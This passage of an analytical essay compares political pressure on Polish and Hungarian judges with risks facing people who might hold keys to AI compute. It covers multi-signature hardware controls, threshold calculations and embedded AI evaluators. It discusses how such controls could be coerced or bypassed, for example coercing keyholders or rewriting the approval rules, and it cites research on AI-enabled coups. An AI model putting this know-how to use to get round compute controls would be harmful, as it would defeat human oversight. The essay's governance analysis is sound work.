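On 17 November an assembly of Tribunal judges lifted both men's immunity, suspended them, and cut Święczkowski's pay by 50 per cent and Sochański's by 25 per cent. The accusations against Święczkowski include misusing surveillance material in an investigation connected with the Pegasus spyware, and obstructing the new judges. His lawyer complained that he had seen only a bare description of the requests and none of the evidence, according to naTemat's *Święczkowski może się pakować. Zgromadzenie TK rozstrzygnęło o immunitetach*. The assembly refused to let prosecutors arrest Święczkowski and rejected two of their requests because of formal defects.

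A three-member disciplinary panel then suspended Święczkowski for twelve months on 26 November, blaming him for the lack of a 2027 budget and for keeping the five new judges from working. Two members of the panel, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were among those five. So was Maciej Berek, who rejected the defence's request that the panel members withdraw, as RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports. Markiewicz had also been a target of the smear campaign as head of Iustitia.

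Święczkowski objected that nobody may judge his own case, and he was right. The organisers had chosen the panel by lot, but a random draw does not make a judge with a stake in the case impartial. Maciej Nawacki had a similar conflict of interest when he took Juszczyszyn off duty in 2019. The surveillance accusations are different because they concern Święczkowski's years as a prosecutor, and he should stand trial on them if the evidence is good.

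### The five signs applied to the new cases

The table applies the five signs of pressure to the main cases.

| Sign | Schab, Radzik and Lasota, October | Personal data cases, July | Pawełczyk-Woicka | Święczkowski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge concerns an official decision | Partly | No | Yes, an administrative order | Partly |
| Suspicious timing | Yes, known for about 17 months | Unclear | Yes, known for five years | Yes, requests arrived on the day of the takeover |
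| Similar conduct by allies goes unpunished | Arguably | Unknown | Arguably | Unknown |
| Accuser controls the tribunal | No, but the minister tried to influence who sits | Unclear | Unclear | Judges he had barred sat on the panel |
| Sanction before the verdict | Yes, up to a month | None known | None known | Yes, twelve months and a pay cut |

There is an innocent explanation for why the proceedings concern old conduct. While Schab's appointees controlled the disciplinary system, nobody was likely to charge Pawełczyk-Woicka for suspending Ferek, and a new government investigating its predecessor will always be dealing with events several years old. This explanation is weaker for the three officers, because Żurek had been minister for over a year when he decided that they could not spend another day in court.

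If the December 2025 ruling was correct, Raczkowska was appointed to a post that was not vacant, yet prosecutors are pursuing only her rivals, which is uncomfortable for the government. It would be unreasonable to charge her for relying on her appointment while Supreme Court judges disagreed about it. But the three men can make much the same defence, at least for the weeks when the court's latest ruling favoured them. The accusation that Radzik hid files is stronger, because hiding them would also have left the judges in those cases unable to get them resolved.

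Żurek, who announced the disciplinary case against Pawełczyk-Woicka, had made a similar mistake himself. She faces the case for ordering a judge off duty without grounds, and the Supreme Court had found in July that Żurek lacked sufficient grounds for his order against Piebiak. Her order was worse because she acted against a judge over a ruling, while Żurek acted on a suspicion of misconduct.

By these signs, the personal data cases look most like ordinary accountability, and the twelve-month suspension of Święczkowski looks most like the old methods. The order against the three officers falls in between. It was far shorter than Juszczyszyn's suspension, and a court that had twice ruled against Żurek was to decide on their immunity.

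Żurek's history makes all of this harder to defend. He has more reason than most to want Radzik and Lasota punished, and a judge with that history would have to withdraw from their case. Żurek could have left the order to the president of their court, who had the same power, and let the prosecutors and disciplinary officers announce their own cases.

Defenders of the government can reply that it has few good alternatives, because Nawrocki can veto new laws on the courts, the old officers would not leave, and European courts have found fault with the bodies that would normally judge them. These are good reasons to bring cases despite an imperfect system, but they do not explain why the minister had to sign the order or why Markiewicz had to sit on the panel.

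The combined office of minister and prosecutor general also invites suspicion in unrelated cases. On 20 November Żurek suspended Beata Marczak, a deputy prosecutor general, for six months. Three days later his office asked parliament to lift the immunity of three politicians in a corruption investigation. Rzeczpospolita's *Jak Szymon Hołownia wykaraskał się z kłopotów za Collegium Humanum. "Rz" ujawnia* reported that two leaders of a smaller party, Polska 2050, were no longer on the list. The newspaper's source did not believe the official reason for Marczak's suspension but also doubted that the list was the motive. One of the three remaining politicians belongs to Tusk's own group, so the choice was not simply partisan. If the prosecutor general were a separate person, fewer people would have wondered whether the minister chose the names.

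### Hungary since April 2026

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had more legal power than the Polish government because his party could change the constitution. He also put public pressure on individuals, demanding that named officeholders resign by 31 May and singling out András Zs. Varga, the president of the Kúria, in posts. The prosecutor general resigned in July.

An elected politician may call for an official to resign, and voters had just given Magyar a large majority for change. But a deadline to resign is also a threat when it comes from someone who can rewrite the constitution. A resignation leaves no decision that a court could review, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the official gave in or wanted to leave. Changes to terms of office and age limits can also remove people, but they apply to whole groups.

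Jaraczewski described the removal of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, and the president of its Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, as perilous but necessary for the rule of law. He also pointed out that Hungary could permanently lose some of its frozen EU funds if it did not meet the conditions in time, which gave Magyar a reason to hurry. János Áder, a former president from Fidesz, told the news site Mandiner that Magyar's side wanted everyone to be afraid. Áder was defending his own party's appointees, but a prime minister who publishes names and a date will predictably cause fear.

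Magyar's party proposed a constitutional amendment that would let judges recall the heads of the courts. Magyar told parliament that two thirds of judges should start the removal of Varga and of György Barna Senyei, the head of the National Office for the Judiciary. Mandiner's *A bírók nem akarják, hogy velük rúgassák ki Kúria és az Országos* (2026) reports that judges who spoke to the news site 24.hu were unenthusiastic. One said that judges perhaps hated nobody more than Varga, but that the attempt would still not get the support of two thirds of them. Another feared serious consequences if it failed, because both men had very wide powers over judges.

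A few anonymous interviews cannot show what most Hungarian judges think, and Mandiner, which sympathises with Fidesz, had a reason to report them. But the fear is easy to understand. The first judges to sign would be exposed to Varga and Senyei until enough colleagues joined them, and would stay exposed if the recall failed. A secret ballot run by someone outside the court administration would remove much of that risk and also protect judges who wanted to vote against the government.

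## What this means for people who hold keys to AI compute

A government that wanted to change how Polish courts ruled had to influence about 10,000 judges. A scheme for controlling AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, might have only seven keyholders, and anyone could quickly learn all their names. Researchers have proposed several such schemes, but none exists yet.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, but that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. A company's executives or a head of government might then take control with very few helpers. This is one reason to want keyholders. If several independent people had to approve the training or deployment of the most capable systems, a would-be ruler would need their cooperation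 too.

### Proposals for shared control

The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three schemes for dividing control of AI compute among several parties. Sastry and colleagues proposed that training should start only when all the required parties have signed cryptographically, and Belfield proposed much the same for large training runs. In the third, chips would need a licence from all or most of a defined set of governments. The survey compares these schemes to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. It finds no prototype and rates the idea "speculative". Nobody has settled who would pick the signatories, how they would keep their keys, or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

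*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the third and most detailed version. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going into and out of the chip. This "guarantee processor" could refuse to carry out very large computations without a valid licence, or require the authorities to sign each training run separately. Licences would expire, because a chip's owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

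The signatories in this proposal are governments, but someone in each government would have to hold and use the key, so individuals could still face pressure.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule, and always letting chips run some small or known-safe computations without a licence. They expect that good physical security could take several years to develop, and they admit that a state with its own chip factories could leave the system by making chips without the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat international trust in the hardware as a precondition for using it in agreements between states.

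AI companies already have a modest version of shared approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires two parties to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This helps against thieves and rogue employees, but it would not restrain the company's management, who presumably decide who can give the authorisation.

### The internet's root key ceremonies

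The nearest working model protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and these signatures all ultimately depend on one "root" key. IANA, the organisation that administers the root, uses this key in a ceremony about four times a year. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, participants usually sign a set of working keys, which then sign the root's records for three months.

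The root key sits inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the participants, says that a device can destroy the key if it detects tampering. Two staff members open two safes, one for the devices and one for the credentials that activate them. Volunteers from outside the organisation, called cryptographic officers, bring the keys that open the safe-deposit boxes holding the credentials. Activating a device takes three of its seven smart cards, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The officers also watch the whole procedure and tell the wider internet community whether the staff carried it out properly, duties listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

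IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* publicly lists the names, countries and years of service of all these volunteers. Some hold shares of a recovery key, including one from Trinidad and Tobago who has served since 2010. The list also names a dozen backups, from countries including Morocco, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Eight new volunteers from four continents joined in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025).

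An AI scheme could copy several of these features. The officer's key is of little use outside the building, because a kidnapper who took it would still need the staff to open the safes and two more cards to activate the device. The backups are in place before anyone needs them. An outsider who doubts the procedure can ask a witness who does not work for IANA.

But the ceremonies are a poor test of how officers respond to political pressure. Officers normally help sign what everyone expects, so a government has little reason to prosecute one. The threshold is also designed to let the ceremony go ahead when officers are absent. Only three of the seven cards are needed, so five officers would have to stay away to stop it. Keyholders who are meant to restrain AI developers would need a higher threshold, so that fewer of them could block an approval.

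### What a 5-of-7 threshold does

Suppose that a training run needs approval from five of seven keyholders. All seven think it is unsafe and would refuse if left alone. Someone then pressures all of them, and each yields with probability 0.3, regardless of what the others do. (The figure is invented, since nobody has measured it.) The chance that at least five yield is the sum of three terms:

- exactly five: 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² ≈ 0.0250
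- exactly six: 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 ≈ 0.0036
- all seven: 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

The total is 2.9 per cent, about a tenth of the risk with a single keyholder.

The same threshold gives much weaker protection against pressure to refuse. Suppose all seven keyholders want to approve a run, but a government wants to stop it because a friend of the president owns a competing company. The government needs only three refusals, since that leaves four approvals. If each keyholder again has a 0.3 probability of giving in, at least three withhold approval 35 per cent of the time.

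These results assume that keyholders yield independently. A prosecution of one keyholder would frighten all the others at once. Suppose that such a common shock occurs with probability 0.2 and raises each keyholder's chance of yielding to 0.8, while without it the chance is 0.175. The average is still 0.3, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3. But after a shock at least five yield 85 per cent of the time, and without one they do so only 0.25 per cent of the time. The overall chance of forced approval is therefore

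0.2 × 0.852 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent, six times the earlier figure. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Approvals needed | Forced approval, independent | Forced approval, common shock | Forced refusal, independent | Forced refusal, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 13% | 21% | 13% | 21% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 17% | 35% | 29% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 12% | 67% | 48% |
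| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 4.2% | 92% | 79% |

If a common shock can frighten all seven keyholders at once, even requiring all seven to approve leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of forced approval. That is higher than the chance under a 5-of-7 rule when keyholders yield independently. Requiring unanimity also lets any one keyholder block everything. Designers would gain more by preventing one event from frightening all the keyholders than by raising the threshold.

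Keyholders will also often disagree honestly, and pressure changes close decisions most easily. If two of the seven sincerely think a run is safe, only three of the other five need to yield, and the chance of forced approval without a common shock rises from 2.9 to 16 per cent. If two sincerely oppose a run, one more refusal blocks it, and pressure on the other five produces at least one refusal 83 per cent of the time.

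The common shock is an assumption inferred from the record on judges, which gives no figure for its size. Some Polish judges kept defying the Disciplinary Chamber after it suspended a colleague, so a prosecution might even make a few keyholders more stubborn.

### How keyholders differ from judges

No court has ruled on the treatment of an AI keyholder, so applying the judges' experience to them is also inference.

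Keyholders may be unable to reverse an approval. An operator can stop a training run halfway, but once the run ends, the operator has a model it can copy, and so does anyone who steals the weights. The rules could also be at risk. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips whose rules can change only if enough pre-specified stakeholders authorise the update, and an update could change the conditions for later updates. Someone who coerced enough keyholders once could therefore make them remove the approval threshold.

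Keyholders would also have no appeal court above them unless somebody created one. If a keyholder refused every run on principle, the operator would have a fair complaint but no body to hear it, and might well target the keyholder personally. A review panel could hear such complaints, though it would be another small group for a government to pressure.

Most keyholders would start without immunity or the support of a profession. Polish judges had the judges' association Iustitia, whose members could replace a few lost salaries by each giving the price of a coffee. If one of seven equally paid keyholders lost her pay, the other six would each have to give up about 17 per cent of theirs to replace it. If three lost their pay, the remaining four would each have to give up 75 per cent.

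A company might also apply pressure. It cannot bring criminal charges, but it can sue keyholders over confidentiality, decline to renew their contracts or brief journalists against them. If it also pays the keyholders, it can do much of this without breaking any rule.

### Keys taken by force

A ruling that a judge is forced to make at gunpoint carries little weight once the judge is free to tell people what happened. But a chip would accept a signature that a key holder made at gunpoint, unless it was designed to account for coercion.

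Owners of cryptocurrency already face this problem, because whoever has the cryptographic key can usually move the money. Kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the company Ledger, and French commandos rescued him after two days (Fortune, 2025). The same article cites a running list by Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin user, which records 18 physical attacks in 2023, 24 in 2024 and eight in January 2025. The true number is probably higher, since some victims don't want to report an attack.

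CertiK, a blockchain security company, counts more cases than Lopp. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* documents 72 verified incidents in 2025, up 75 per cent, which implies about 41 in 2024, compared with Lopp's 24. Kidnapping was the main method, and over 40 per cent of the cases were in Europe. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* reports that CertiK found 52 cases in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period of 2025.

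These figures show that kidnappers can find people with valuable keys and that more of them are trying, but they don't measure the risk to people who hold keys to AI compute. Very many people own cryptocurrency, so 72 attacks a year is a tiny rate. Those attackers also want money they can spend, and an ordinary gang has little use for permission to train an AI model. The people who might want it, such as a state's secret service or somebody attempting a coup, would be fewer but much better equipped. A kidnapper would also usually need several victims at once to reach the threshold.

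### Immunity and legal defence

The simplest immunity would protect a keyholder from liability for what she approves or refuses. Prosecutors could still charge her with taking a bribe, because the money would be the evidence.

Inviolability is harder to design well, as its failures in Poland and Turkey showed. The lessons for keyholders would be to name, before any dispute arises, an independent body that decides whether to lift immunity, and to limit any exception for people caught in the act to what somebody witnessed. If the body refuses to lift immunity, its decision should stand unless new evidence appears, so that prosecutors cannot keep appealing until one panel agrees.

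If a keyholder has sold an approval, a request to an outside body to lift her immunity could give her a few weeks to destroy messages or leave the country. The body could suspend her key during an inquiry, as long as the accuser does not choose who uses it in the meantime. Immunity has to come from a legislature, because a prosecutor can ignore a promise in a company's contract. A scheme with keyholders in four countries would need four laws or a treaty, and some parliaments would surely refuse.

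Paid legal defence is easier to arrange. Polish judges relied on unpaid lawyers, but keyholders could not count on a whole profession to volunteer. From the day a keyholder is appointed, an independent trust could hold money to cover her legal fees and lost salary. In the earlier example of an official deciding under risk, covering just over a third of her loss would be enough to keep her from yielding.

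The trust would inevitably pay for some guilty people's lawyers. It could reclaim its payments for lost salary after a final conviction for bribery, but it should not make an accused keyholder prove her innocence before it pays. Money also can't do much about the threat of prison. A promise to pay his lawyer would probably not have made a Turkish judge facing ten years in prison feel safe.

### Keyholders in several countries

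Spreading keyholders across countries addresses the common shock most directly. Suppose three countries have two keyholders each, a fourth has one, and each country has an independent 0.2 chance of a shock. Every keyholder still yields 30 per cent of the time on average, but the chance of forced approval falls from 17 to about 5 per cent. The chance of forced refusal rises from 29 to 36 per cent, so the arrangement helps only against forced approval.

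The benefit is smaller if the countries all depend on the same powerful ally, whose threats would frighten all the keyholders. A foreign keyholder may also be acting for her own government. Hungarian newspapers made roughly that accusation against judges who had only visited an embassy. It would be more plausible against foreigners who could stop a national AI project, and many governments would refuse to give them that power.

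Even if keyholders live abroad, the government of the country where a cluster stands can seize the building, and control of the chips then depends on whether they really refuse to work without signatures. If keyholders must attend in person, as they do for the root key, the host government can also arrest them when they arrive. Letting them sign from home avoids that but makes kidnapping more useful. A scheme could use two sites in different countries and let each keyholder choose which to attend, though both sites would need guarding.

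### A delay before approval takes effect

If an approval took effect only after two weeks, and any keyholder could withdraw hers before then, a kidnapper would have to hold enough people for the whole period. Colleagues would have time to notice that someone was missing. Balland's captors held him for two days, so a 24-hour delay would not have been enough in his case.

The delay would do little harm to planned training runs, because an operator could ask for approval while still preparing. It would be more dangerous in an emergency, such as when a company needs to deploy a model quickly to repair software that criminals are already attacking. The rules could allow a shorter delay if all seven keyholders agree. An order to stop a run should take effect immediately, since waiting could defeat its purpose.

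A delay of a few weeks offers very little protection against legal pressure, because someone who can keep a case open for a year or two can easily wait another two weeks for a signature.

### Replacing a keyholder

The rule for handling the key of someone who is arrested or suspended may matter more than any other. If an absent keyholder counts as a refusal, a prosecutor can block every run by charging three people. If the approval threshold falls with the number of keyholders, a government that wants a run approved can remove keyholders who refuse until those left are enough to approve the run. If the government or the operator can appoint a replacement, it has little need to intimidate keyholders.

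There is fairly good evidence that replacement is a danger, since Poland's Law and Justice party got a friendlier Constitutional Tribunal by choosing new judges. The claim that keyholders would behave similarly is an inference, but a government would have the same reason to prefer a loyal newcomer to a frightened incumbent.

A better method would be to choose backup keyholders before any dispute, as happens for the root key ceremonies, and to draw a replacement by lot from those outside the accuser's country. The accused keyholder would get her key back if an independent body cleared her or a fixed period ended without a decision. Because the time limit could return a key to a guilty keyholder whose case was slow, the independent body could extend it, but should have to publish its reasons.

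Backups also have drawbacks. Each one needs vetting and training and is another person somebody could bribe. Whoever draws up the list of backups gains influence over decisions made years later, and a patient government would try to put its friends on it. Fixed terms for backups and several nominating organisations would slow such an effort, but it could still succeed.

### Public alarm and secret identities

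Rules could require a keyholder to report it in a public log within a day if anyone charges her, searches her home, audits her taxes or threatens her. Other keyholders would then know that her approval might be forced, and journalists could start asking questions. Outsiders could follow Poland's suspended judges by name, which suggests that publicity has some value for people who are targeted.

An automatic halt after every alarm would be a mistake, because someone like the man who reported the Hungarian judges' embassy visit to prosecutors could stop a training run just by sending a complaint. A more modest rule would lengthen the delay and bring the keyholders together to confirm their approvals. An alarm would also publicize the accusation. Many readers who saw that prosecutors had charged a keyholder with fraud would never learn that the prosecutors later dropped the case. The keyholder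 should be able to publish her answer in the same entry.

In some cases, a secrecy order would also forbid a keyholder to mention an investigation, so her colleagues could not take an empty log as evidence that she was not under investigation. They could still ask her to confirm her approval in person and decide for themselves what a refusal meant.

Keeping keyholders' identities secret would avoid much of this and make keyholders harder for criminals to find. CertiK reports that attackers use publicly available information to choose their victims. Newspapers also couldn't smear keyholders they couldn't name. But a determined government could probably identify secret keyholders from payments and travel records, and it could then pressure them without any colleague or journalist noticing. Secrecy would also rule out the kind of public support Igor Tuleya received when Polish judges signed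 a statement for him.

Outsiders also could not check whether a secret keyholder owned shares in the company whose runs she approved, or whether five of the seven had once worked for it. A compromise would be to publish names and financial interests but protect home addresses, family details and travel plans. Poland's justice minister denied Waldemar Żurek roughly this kind of protection, so somebody other than the government should decide whether keyholders get it.

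### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody holds the kind of keys to AI compute that these proposals describe, but a few identifiable people have recently taken jobs with some of the same risks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the move. Embedded evaluators examine a company's models and safety practices. They cannot stop a training run, but what they publish could embarrass the company or delay a release.

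In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The six team members have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

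That last right can alert the public in a small way, and it does the company little harm if its requests are reasonable. Anthropic compared the arrangement to supervisors who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison leaves out that bank supervisors have a public authority behind them, while this access depends on a voluntary commitment by the company under assessment.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each group's access depends on what its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge because they did not include employee-level access.

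The evaluators' position is weak in other ways. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and evaluators' possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay for the work. An evaluator that depends on one company's money has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody threatens it.

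Employees who talk to evaluators may also feel exposed. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations.

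A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and Balesni is a party to the dispute. The most useful comparison would be with employees who handled similar information carelessly but did not talk to evaluators. If those employees kept their jobs, the two men's suspicion would be much better supported. An agreement made in advance could reduce such disputes by listing what employees may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the company decide whether an employee disclosed too much.
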